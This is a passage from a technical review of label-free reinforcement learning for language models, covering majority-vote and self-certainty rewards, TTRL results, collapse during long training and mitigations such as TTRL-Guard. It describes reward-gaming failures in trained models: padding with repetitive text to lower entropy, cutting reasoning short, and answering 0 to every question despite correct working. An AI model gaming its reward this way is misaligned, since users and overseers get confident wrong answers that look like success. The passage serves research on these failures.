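Suppose there are 100 questions, and the majority answer to each has an agreement rate of 50%. The majority answer is right on 60 questions and wrong on the other 40, where the right answer gets 20% of the samples. On every question, the remaining samples are split among other wrong answers that get 10% each.

One random sample is right with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. If training makes every majority answer unanimous, single-sample accuracy rises from 38% to 60%. The table shows the steps in between, assuming β = 1 and no interaction between questions. A sample's confidence is the share of samples that give the same answer, and the scores include every sample.

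| Full updates | Accuracy (pass@1) | Mean confidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 31% | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 48% | 55% | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 55% | 78% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 58% | 91% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Limit | 60% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The model starts out slightly underconfident and ends up overconfident by 40 points. The third update adds about 3 points of accuracy and 13 points of confidence, so most of the benefit comes early while overconfidence keeps growing. Agreement also gradually stops separating right from wrong, although before training a right sample would usually have had more company than a wrong one. (Among the majority answers alone there was nothing to lose in this example, since they all started at 50%.)

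The model has learned no new answers either. A majority vote gets the same 60 questions right before and after training. After training, each individual sample gives the majority answer, so voting is no longer needed. But pass@10 falls from 96% to 60%, because the model no longer produces the right answers to the other 40 questions.

How much accuracy rises depends on the mix of questions. If only 30 of the 100 majority answers were right and the other percentages stayed the same, accuracy would rise only from 29% to 30%. Agreement would still rise to 100%, so the model would be overconfident by 70 points.

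A proper scoring rule works very differently. It is a way of scoring a stated probability so that, on average, the best strategy is to report the honest one. The Brier score is an example. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states a probability *q*, the expected penalty is

$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2$$

This penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it equals 0.24. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.40, which is also the Brier score in the last row of the table. The expected majority reward for a settled majority answer is its probability *p*, so it is highest at *p* = 1 whether the answer has a 60% chance of being right or no chance.

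Some methods for training stated confidence use the Brier score as a reward, but this requires an outcome to compare the probability with, which label-free training doesn't have. Reinforcement learning with an answer key isn't a proper scoring rule for agreement either, since its reward is also highest when every sample gives the same answer. But the answer key at least ensures that the rewarded answer is correct on the training questions.

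### More samples reduce noise but not bias

As noted earlier, a larger vote can't correct a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise for questions with two possible answers, by splitting the chance of a wrong pseudo-label, *U*, into two components:

$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V$$

*B* is 1 if the model's long-run majority answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. *V* is the chance that a vote over a limited number of samples differs from that long-run majority. When the long-run majority is right, the formula reduces to *U* = *V*, and sampling noise is the only source of error. When it is wrong, *U* = 1 − *V*, and the pseudo-label is right only when sampling noise makes the vote differ from the long-run majority.

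Suppose the model gets one question right on 60% of samples and another right on 40%. With nine samples per vote, *V* is about 27% for both, so the pseudo-label is wrong about 27% of the time on the first question and 73% on the second. With 101 samples, *V* falls to about 2%, and the error rates become about 2% and 98%. The average error rate over the two questions is 50% with either number of samples.

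Only *V* depends on the number of samples. The paper's upper limit on the trained model's error still includes the share of questions with a wrong long-run majority, no matter how many samples are in each vote or how many questions are in the training set. The paper concludes that wrong majorities can't generally be identified without outside supervision.

More samples still make training less erratic, and they reduce the average error if the majority answer is right for most questions. But when the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples also make it less likely that the right answer will win the vote by chance.

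### What exploration can and can't do

Another possible remedy is to reward the model for keeping its answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong such an exploration term has to be for a single question. In their simplest case, the reward for a sample is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and the exploration term pulls the model towards giving all *n* answers equal probability, with strength *c*. There are three regimes:

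- If *c* is below 1/*n*, almost every starting point ends with one dominant answer, and that is the answer that was most common at the start.
- If *c* is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), every starting point ends with all answers equally likely.
- In between, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. They come from balancing the two forces. If the leading answer has probability *M* and the others share the rest equally, the forces cancel when

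$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side is largest at *M* = ½, which gives the upper boundary. It falls to 1/*n* when the leader is no more likely than the other answers, which gives the lower boundary. *c* must exceed 0.18 to stop a leader with 20% from taking over, and 0.27 if the leader already has 40%. The *c* needed to maintain exploration is therefore smallest early in training, before one answer becomes much more likely than the rest.

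Whenever this kind of exploration prevents one answer from dominating, it makes all answers equally likely, so the model loses any preference it had for right answers. Below the lower boundary, one answer still dominates, but less completely. With ten answers and *c* = 0.05, that answer ends with about 95% of the probability instead of 100%.

The boundaries also depend on the reward. For the majority reward with ten answers and groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang calculate them to be 0.36 and 0.77 before GRPO's normalisation, assuming one leading answer with all others equal. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't act as exploration in this sense, because it changes only how fast the model collapses.

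A bonus for rare answers is less blunt. Each sample receives an extra reward of −*c*_b log(*N*/*G*), where *G* is the size of the group, *N* is the number of samples in it with the same answer and *c*_b is the strength of the bonus. Near collapse, a typical group that still provides any signal has *G* − 1 samples with the leading answer and one with another. The odd one out gets no majority reward but a bonus of *c*_b log *G*. Each of the others gets a reward of 1 and a tiny bonus of −*c*_b log((*G* − 1)/*G*). The odd one out comes out ahead when

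$$c_b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

If the bonus is part of the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the threshold is 0.51 for groups of eight and 0.24 for groups of 64. In a group of eight with one dissenter, the standard deviation of the majority reward is only 0.33, so dividing by it triples the reward's advantage. A bonus added after the division doesn't get that boost, so near collapse its strength must be 1.55. When the model's answers still vary widely, the threshold is lower, about 1.38 for free-form answers. These thresholds come from exact sums over the possible groups, which don't prove that the resulting mix of answers is stable, but the thresholds measured in a training test on MATH-500 were close to the predicted ones.

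Even a bonus of the right strength can't make a correct minority answer the most probable one. Hwang and Hwang prove this for any reward and exploration term that treat all answers alike, meaning that relabelling the answers would change only the labels. Under such a rule, two answers with equal probabilities receive equal updates and stay equal. If training changes the probabilities smoothly, a less probable answer can't overtake a more probable one, because the two would first have to become equal and would then stay equal.

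For the question at the start of this section, the bonus could keep the right answer among the samples, but the wrong answer would remain the most likely. Keeping the right answer is still useful if a separate checker later picks it out. The proof applies to the average update on one question, so random sampling and shared parameters can still reorder the answers. Neither tends to favour the right answer. Favouring it reliably requires a signal that treats right and wrong answers differently, such as the output of a program that checks them.

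## Accuracy during label-free training on mathematics

Researchers have tested agreement and certainty rewards mostly on mathematics, because a program can compare final answers and they can measure changes in accuracy against a withheld answer key. Accuracy often rises sharply in these runs, sometimes about as much as it does when the reward uses the answer key. If training continues long enough, accuracy usually falls while the reward keeps rising.

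### Gains in short runs

The best-known results come from test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the test questions without their answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 64 samples per question, took the majority answer as the pseudo-label and updated the model on 32 of the samples. They trained separately on each of four question sets: AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American invitational competition), AMC (easier competition problems), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The table shows the percentage of individual samples that were correct before and after training.

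| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

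Every model in the table improved on all three mathematics sets. The changes on GPQA were much smaller, and one model got slightly worse. The method also raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already gone through extensive reasoning training, from 51.7% to 69.2%. Mistral-Nemo did not improve on the same problems, and its accuracy went from 0.8% to zero.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well as a copy trained on the same 500 questions with the answer key. Training on one question set also improved its accuracy on the others, so the model had learned more than a list of answers.

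The trained models were more accurate than a majority vote over the untrained models' samples. He et al. drew 1,024 samples per problem from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the majority answer was right 50.8% of the time. After training, a single sample was right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5B model, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. In their appendix, He et al. identify the question set as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are the ones that Zuo et al. report for AMC. In the simplest theory, each question develops separately, so accuracy after training cannot exceed that of the initial majority answers. These models exceeded it, so training on some questions must have improved the answers to others.

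Papers on certainty rewards reported similar results. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses self-certainty as its only reward. The paper reports that Intuitor matches GRPO with an answer key on mathematics, and does as well or sometimes better on tasks outside the training domain, such as writing code. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) introduced RENT, which rewards low token entropy, and reports gains for several model families and sizes on five question sets, from primary-school word problems to GPQA.

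*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of entropy minimisation in the post-training of language models. Their method, EM-RL, has two versions. One rewards low token entropy, and the other rewards a high average log-probability of the sampled tokens. He and colleagues later ran longer training with a set of rewards that included both.

### What happens when training continues

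*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) tested the majority reward on questions outside the training set. The training problems came from three collections, one of which contained AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and the test problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with the answer key. It peaked at roughly double the untrained model's accuracy, then collapsed with further training. The paper recommends using a small validation set with correct answers to find the peak, and stopping there. That seems practical, but it means the procedure needs some labels.

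He et al. studied the decline in more detail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on about 17,000 mathematics problems from DAPO-17k. Each training step used 64 problems, with eight samples per problem. They also trained a copy with the answer key, and tested both on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 with 32 samples per problem.

Early in training, accuracy with the majority reward matched or beat accuracy with the answer-key reward on all three test sets. Later, the average reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Reward accuracy, the share of samples that received the same reward from the majority vote as they would have from the answer key, also fell.

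Badly chosen settings might have caused the decline, so He et al. varied four settings for each of five rewards. Some made a big difference to training with the majority reward. When the trainer split each batch of 64 problems into 64 updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps, probably because most of those updates used samples and rewards from an outdated version of the model. Training was most stable with one update per batch. A small penalty for drifting from the original model (β = 0.005) delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. This fits the theory, in which such a weak penalty barely limits how dominant the leading answer can become.

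With 32 samples per problem the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for the whole pass through the data. He and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse with more samples to a stronger majority signal. The way GRPO computes advantages probably also contributes. If an answer has 95% of the probability, about 66% of groups of eight will be unanimous and provide no training signal, compared with 19% of groups of 32. Larger groups therefore keep pushing the model towards the leading answer for longer.

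He and colleagues then combined the most stable settings. The model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked both agreement and accuracy while training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. With the majority reward, agreement rose much faster than with the answer key and soon reached its upper limit, while accuracy levelled off at around step 125. They repeated the comparison on other models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500.

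| Model | Untrained | Majority reward | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2 | 51.6 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.0 | 54.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.2 | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7 | 32.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 62.1 | 63.2 |

Training with the majority reward produced between 38% and 97% of the gain from training with the answer key, depending on the model. The gap was widest for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, where accuracy reached 22% with the majority reward and 63% with the answer key. These runs trained and tested on the same 30 problems, so the model could have memorised some of the answers when it had the key. Even so, the two methods' nearly equal results on MATH-500 don't extend to every model and question set.

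### How each reward fails

He and colleagues found three patterns of failure among their five rewards, and most of the differences follow from the formulas.

Using the probability of the whole sample as the reward made answers shorter and shorter. This probability is a product over tokens, so it shrinks with every token added. If each token has a probability of 0.99, an answer of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.37, and one of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.007. Leaving out the reasoning can therefore raise the reward more than improving the reasoning would. He and colleagues expect that correcting for length would reduce this problem.

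The two entropy rewards, including the version based on average log-probability, already correct for length because they average over tokens. But averaging also lets the model raise its reward by adding predictable text. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 800 tokens of a repeated phrase, each with an entropy of 0.01, the average for the whole sample drops to about 0.11. The reward is then much higher, although the solution is no better. In the experiment, these rewards did lead to repetitive text.

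Accuracy declined more gradually under the majority reward and self-certainty, and it did not collapse under either during the first pass through the data. The majority reward depends only on the final answer, so shortening or padding a response does not directly raise it. The reward can still rise if the model gives the same wrong answer more often.

The stability of self-certainty is harder to explain. He et al. argue that rewarding distance from a uniform distribution sharpens the model less aggressively. But self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so predictable padding should raise it too. In their tests, changing the number of samples or the size of the updates made very little difference, but self-certainty improved accuracy less than the other rewards did.

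Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, got the opposite result. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty but remained stable with the majority reward. The two groups used different models, training problems and answer-length limits, and He and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward separately. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Self-certainty is apparently not safe in general, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) proposes replacing the self-certainty average with comparisons between samples to make the gains last.

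### Why small question sets are more stable

He and colleagues found that training on more data made collapse more likely with the majority reward, although more data usually reduces overfitting. They drew random subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, rewards rose while reward accuracy fell. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, and all of the runs with 512 did.

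They attribute this to local overfitting on a small set, where the model becomes very consistent on those few problems without changing much elsewhere. Measurements of how far the model moved from its starting point support this explanation. The KL divergence was only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that with 512.

The majority reward also stops changing the model's answer to a problem once all its samples for that problem agree. A model with 32 training problems trains on each one 600 times, so its samples can agree on all of them early in the run. With 16,384 problems, it trains on most of them only once, so it keeps getting new problems on which its samples disagree. The result also fits Ding's theory of collective collapse, in which more questions give a shared bias more time to grow.

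This helps to explain why TTRL works as well as it does, since most of its question sets are small. MATH-500 is almost as large as the smallest set on which training collapsed, but Zuo and colleagues passed through it only 10 times, whereas 600 steps on 512 problems amount to about 37 passes. He and colleagues compared set sizes directly by training their model, in separate runs, on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and on all of DAPO-17k. Accuracy on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 rose and stabilised in the first run, but rose and then fell in the second.

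For that reason, they recommend test-time training as a safe use of these rewards. "Safe" here means that accuracy on the benchmarks didn't fall, not that the model's answers to the training questions became correct.

### Differences between models

The effect of the majority reward can depend on the model being trained. He et al. compared Qwen and Llama models trained with this reward on DAPO-17k. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. A version first trained on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) improved for a while before it also collapsed. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning, stayed above 80% throughout.

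Smaller models remained stable for longer in two comparisons: Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical training outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward. There are few such comparisons, though, and Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL worked better on larger models. A larger model may well gain more in a short run but collapse earlier in a long one.

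Rahman and colleagues found that the majority reward brought lasting improvement only to a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which improved whether it was trained on mathematics or science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics. Zuo and colleagues had reported large gains for the same Llama model, including a rise from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500, but they trained on the test questions themselves, while Rahman and colleagues trained on other problems. A model can become more accurate on the questions it practises without getting better at mathematics in general.

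The difference between the families probably comes from how developers trained the models, since Rahman and colleagues could change it with further training. They fine-tuned a Llama-3.2-3B base model on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning written out. After that, training with the majority reward improved the model's accuracy on questions outside the training set. The improvement was larger if they had also trained the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned on the same problems with only the final solutions, the majority reward didn't improve accuracy on those questions, even with the extra mathematical text.

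### Explaining the early gains

Accuracy can rise without a model getting better at mathematics. Before this training, a model may be able to solve a problem but put the answer in the wrong format, or keep writing until it reaches the length limit. In RENT's experiments, for example, the Qwen2.5-Math models started with scores at or near zero because they often failed to follow the instructions, and RENT gives this as the reason for their large gains.

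The TTRL results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B show signs of the same problem. Zuo and colleagues trained separately on the five difficulty levels of MATH-500:

| Difficulty level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean length before (tokens) | Mean length after (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
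| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

Before training, the model was less accurate on level 1, the easiest problems, than on level 4, and it gave its longest answers on level 1. Many of those answers probably reached the 3,072-token limit, which would explain the low accuracy better than a lack of mathematical knowledge. After training, harder problems got longer answers and mostly lower accuracy, as one would expect. A large part of the 45-point gain on level 1 may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers.

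*No Free Lunch* (2025) also found that models without instruction tuning gained the most. On these models, rewards based on internal signals initially matched or surpassed answer-key training, but they did little for instruction-tuned models. He and colleagues describe a related explanation that early gains come from learning the output format, and later losses come from suppressing the uncertain transitional words that help a model reason. They doubt that entropy alone explains the pattern, because the base models they compared started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones and still collapsed sooner.

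Baselines can also differ a lot between papers. Zuo and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B went from 82.3% to 89.3% on MATH-500. Yang, Xia and colleagues used the same method on a model of the same name and report a rise from 50.1% to 87.3%. The final scores are almost the same, but the gain is 7 points in one paper and 37 in the other, probably because the two groups ran the untrained model differently. Rahman and colleagues cite a warning by Chandak and colleagues that baselines reported too low may inflate the apparent benefits of this kind of training.

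Formatting doesn't explain all of the gains. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B already solved 90% of MATH-500 before training, so it clearly could present an answer, yet it still improved on AIME. Sharpening is a plausible source of such gains, and we can estimate its possible contribution for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AMC. A single sample from the untrained model was right 35.6% of the time and a large majority vote 50.8% of the time, so sharpening each question separately could add about 15 points. The reported gain was 32.5 points, which leaves about 17 points to explain.

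He and colleagues take the remainder as evidence that the model became more capable. It may have, but better formatting and shorter answers could also carry over from one question to the next. The remainder may also be smaller than it looks, because TTRL reached only 56.2%, about 5 points above the majority vote, when Yang, Xia and colleagues reran it on this model and question set.

Zuo and colleagues have their own explanation for why training works even when the vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was initially right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that most samples, though wrong, differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

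The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the rewards on a question can be correct while training reinforces only a wrong answer. Suppose the wrong majority answer has 16% of the samples, the right answer has 4%, and other wrong answers share the remaining 80%. Then 80% of the rewards are correct, but under GRPO each sample with the wrong majority answer gets an advantage of about +2.3, and every other sample, including the right ones, gets −0.44. Yang, Xia and colleagues also reject the optimistic reading and consider the pull towards consistent answers a major reason training stalls.

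A more serious objection is that Qwen models can improve under rewards that carry no information about correctness. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones, and methods that succeeded on one model family often failed on others. If random rewards can raise a model's score, a higher score after training on majority votes doesn't show that the votes were informative. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same questions with random rewards and compare the results.

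Rahman and colleagues' own experiment with false labels suggests the same. For some training problems, they replaced the correct answer with the wrong answer the model gave most often, which imitates the mistakes of a majority vote. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains even when 70% of the labels were false, but Llama models deteriorated once half were false. On mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were false, which suggests that it was simply memorising whatever answers it received.

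He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority reward on 32 problems, selected because the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the samples. One or two votes were right at a few early steps, and every vote was wrong after step 100, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 went up. These gains can't have come from learning correct answers to the training problems, so the model must have picked up something more general, such as a better format or a greater tendency to use methods it already knew.

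Another possible weakness of Qwen's results is that its training data contained some of the benchmark problems. This concern is partly why He et al. included Llama models. If so, label-free training might make it easier for Qwen to recall solutions it had already seen, which would raise scores on old competitions more than on new ones.

These explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes probably differs between models. Changes in formatting and length may account for much of the gain in a Qwen base model whose answers ramble, while sharpening seems more important in a model that already follows instructions well. In either case, the model can improve without learning any new mathematics from the reward.

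### Degenerate output and fluent errors

"Collapse" can refer to several kinds of failure, some much easier to notice than others. A developer can spot very short answers or endless repetition without an answer key, by checking the output's length or skimming the text, and can then stop the run.

Rahman and colleagues describe a case in which the text itself stayed coherent. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with the majority reward, and by step 846 the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and a resisting torque, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Because all samples agreed, each received the full reward of 1.

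The model could evidently still solve these two problems, but after training its final answers no longer followed from its reasoning, because only the final answer affected the reward. The solutions would look sensible to anyone who read only the reasoning, but comparing the final answers to different questions would reveal the failure immediately, again without an answer key.

He and colleagues measure collapse by the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which captures this kind of failure. A wrong sample that disagrees with the majority gets a reward of 0, which is correct, so a model with scattered wrong answers would still have high reward accuracy. Reward accuracy falls below 1% only when nearly all samples agree with the majority and are wrong. This happens across thousands of problems, including ones the model could previously solve, which suggests a shared answer like the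 0 above, though the measure can't confirm it.

Among seven models, those that took longer to reach this point tended to gain more from training with an answer key. He and colleagues therefore propose the collapse step as an efficient way to choose a model for reinforcement learning. They say it requires no correct answers, but calculating reward accuracy, as they define it, does require them.

The hardest failure to detect is a model that gives a different, plausible wrong answer to each question and repeats it consistently. Its answers have a normal length and the reward is high, so without an answer key or some other outside check, this looks exactly like success. The run on 32 problems with wrong majorities ended in this state or close to it. Agreement on the training problems grew, but not one vote was correct. Accuracy on AIME and AMC rose during the same run, so the benchmark scores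 did not reveal the failure.

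## What happens to single questions, and which interventions help

A model's benchmark score can rise by ten points because the model learned to solve questions it always got wrong, or because it became consistently right on questions it used to get right half the time, while permanently losing the ability to answer others. The average score doesn't show which happened, so several groups have tracked individual questions through training.

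### Training on one question at a time

He and colleagues picked 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately, with 100 passes over the problem and eight samples per pass. They rewarded certainty, measured as the average log-probability of a sample's tokens, instead of using a vote. During training they tracked whether the model's greedy answer and the highest-reward sample were each correct.

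Training changed whether the greedy answer was right on only three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, a net gain of one correct answer. During training, the highest-reward sample was usually right on the two problems that improved, but alternated between right and wrong on the one that got worse. On the other 22 problems, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong.

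Sharpening can change the greedy answer because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most likely complete solution. Suppose a model starts with method A 55% of the time and method B 45% of the time, and its best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A, although the complete solution using B is more probable (0.41 against 0.17). A certainty reward favours the B solution, and once B becomes the more likely start, the greedy answer changes, which corrects an error only if B is the right method.

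He and colleagues then chose six problems on which the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, trained the model on each one separately, and tested it on two other problems. The model still got the training problems wrong, but its greedy answers to both test problems went from wrong to right. Similarly, when they used the majority reward to train on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong, accuracy rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

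Both findings can be true because all questions share the same parameters. Training on one problem entrenches the wrong answer to it. That answer is unlikely to carry over to other problems, but a general tendency to stick with one method can.

As a rough illustration, suppose that training on one problem also squares the answer probabilities on every other problem and then normalises them. If the right answer to another problem has a probability of 50% and two wrong answers have 30% and 20%, the right answer rises to 66%. If a wrong answer has 50% and the right one has 30%, the right one falls to 24%. Average accuracy on unseen problems therefore rises if the model's most likely answers to them are mostly right, even if every answer it was trained on was wrong.

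However, the two test problems are the same two that went from wrong to right when He and colleagues trained on them directly, so sharpening was already known to help there. The same training would probably have done harm on a problem where the model's most confident samples are wrong.

### How right answers disappear

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked whole question sets through training with the majority reward. It counted a question as learned if accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%, and as degraded if accuracy started at 50% or higher and fell by more than 20 percentage points. Across three models and two question sets (AIME 2025 and MATH-500), 44.5% of questions were reliably right throughout, 21.6% degraded and 0.7% were learned.

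On MATH-500, 53.8% of questions degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which was already reliable on most of the questions.

Lin and colleagues emphasise that degraded questions outnumber learned ones by 31 to 1. This ratio makes the training look worse than it was, because the definitions of "degraded" and "learned" aren't symmetrical. A question that improves from 30% to 100%, the kind of gain that sharpening produces, doesn't count as learned. The paper classes it as "marginal stable", together with questions that hardly changed.

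The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' report that the same model's accuracy on the same question set rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Degraded questions lost 63 points on average. Even if every question had ended as high as its category allows, average accuracy would have been only about 45%. The two sets of figures may come from different checkpoints.

Among the MATH-500 questions that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer initially won about 58% of the votes, but by the last third of training it almost never won. The share of samples that were right fell from 41.1% while majority answers were still changing often to 3.3% once they had settled. At that rate, a group of 32 samples contains about one right answer, which has no realistic chance of winning the vote. Lin and colleagues call the period before this happens the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window"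 and found that degraded questions rarely recovered afterwards.

One proposed warning sign is the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It needs no answer key, and it dropped before accuracy did. But it also drops when the model settles on right answers, so developers can't use it to identify the questions where the model is settling on wrong ones.

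Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, studied the same process by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 370 MATH-500 questions and comparing each reward with the one an answer key would have given. About 94% of the rewards were correct at both the beginning and end of training. Of the errors in the last 15 updates, 82% were rewards for wrong samples, and the rest were right samples that received no reward.

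The problem was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AMC 2023. Over the whole run, 14,571 of the 30,281 rewarded samples (48%) were wrong, while only 221 right samples went unrewarded. The second number is small partly because few right samples remain once a wrong answer dominates.

### Removing the wrong votes

If wrong majority answers cause the eventual collapse, training without them should be stable. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested this on three Qwen3 models with the majority reward and about 17,000 mathematics problems. In one version, they compared each majority answer with the correct one and gave the question zero weight if they differed.

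With the ordinary majority reward, accuracy rose and then fell as usual, and the share of correct votes declined steadily before the drop. With the wrong votes masked, accuracy remained stable. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and on logic puzzles. This is the most direct evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse, because the two versions differed only in whether those votes counted.

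Masking requires knowing the correct answer to every question, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a label-free method. It also doesn't correct wrong majorities, because the model gets no training signal on those questions. The practical interventions are meant to achieve a similar effect with less information.

### Keeping minority answers alive

The least demanding interventions use only the votes. One is Hwang and Hwang's bonus for rare answers, whose thresholds follow from the theory of collapse. It raised pass@32 in training but lowered pass@1. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If the right answer to a question falls to 0.1% of samples, it has about a 3% chance of appearing at least once in 32 samples. If a bonus keeps it at 5%, the chance is 81%. But the same bonus also preserves wrong answers on questions the model had mastered, and if they take 5% of the samples, pass@1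 on those questions falls by five points. Because the bonus adds no information from outside the vote, it can preserve a right answer but can't make it the majority answer.

Lin and colleagues' own remedy, TTRL-Guard, uses the history of the votes. It has three parts:

- While a question's majority answer keeps changing, its rewards count for less.
- During that period, other answers with at least a quarter of the samples also get a small reward.
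- Once a contested question has settled on one answer, the trainer skips most further updates on it.

The table compares what happened to the MATH-500 questions with and without these measures.

| | Llama-3.2-3B, majority reward | Llama-3.2-3B, TTRL-Guard | Qwen2.5-7B, majority reward | Qwen2.5-7B, TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded, including marginal cases | 60.2% | 28.0% | 15.8% | 5.4% |
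| Right throughout | 2.8% | 32.0% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Learned | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Wrong throughout | 36.4% | 35.2% | 20.2% | 22.0% |

TTRL-Guard protected many right answers but corrected almost no persistent errors. The share of questions that were wrong throughout fell by about one point for Llama and rose by about two for Qwen. Pass@1 rose less than the first row suggests, from 52.1% to 57.3% for Llama and from 81.0% to 82.0% for Qwen. Lin and colleagues say their method helps most when initial accuracy is between 30% and 70%, since a model with near-zero accuracy has few right answers to protect.

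### Rephrased questions and a slower teacher

A wrong answer may depend on how a question is worded. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase every training question but not to solve any. The model in training answers both versions, and the majority answer to each version serves as the pseudo-label for the other. This can catch errors caused by a particular phrase, but not a habitual error, such as averaging 30 and 60 km/h, that the model makes however the journey is described.

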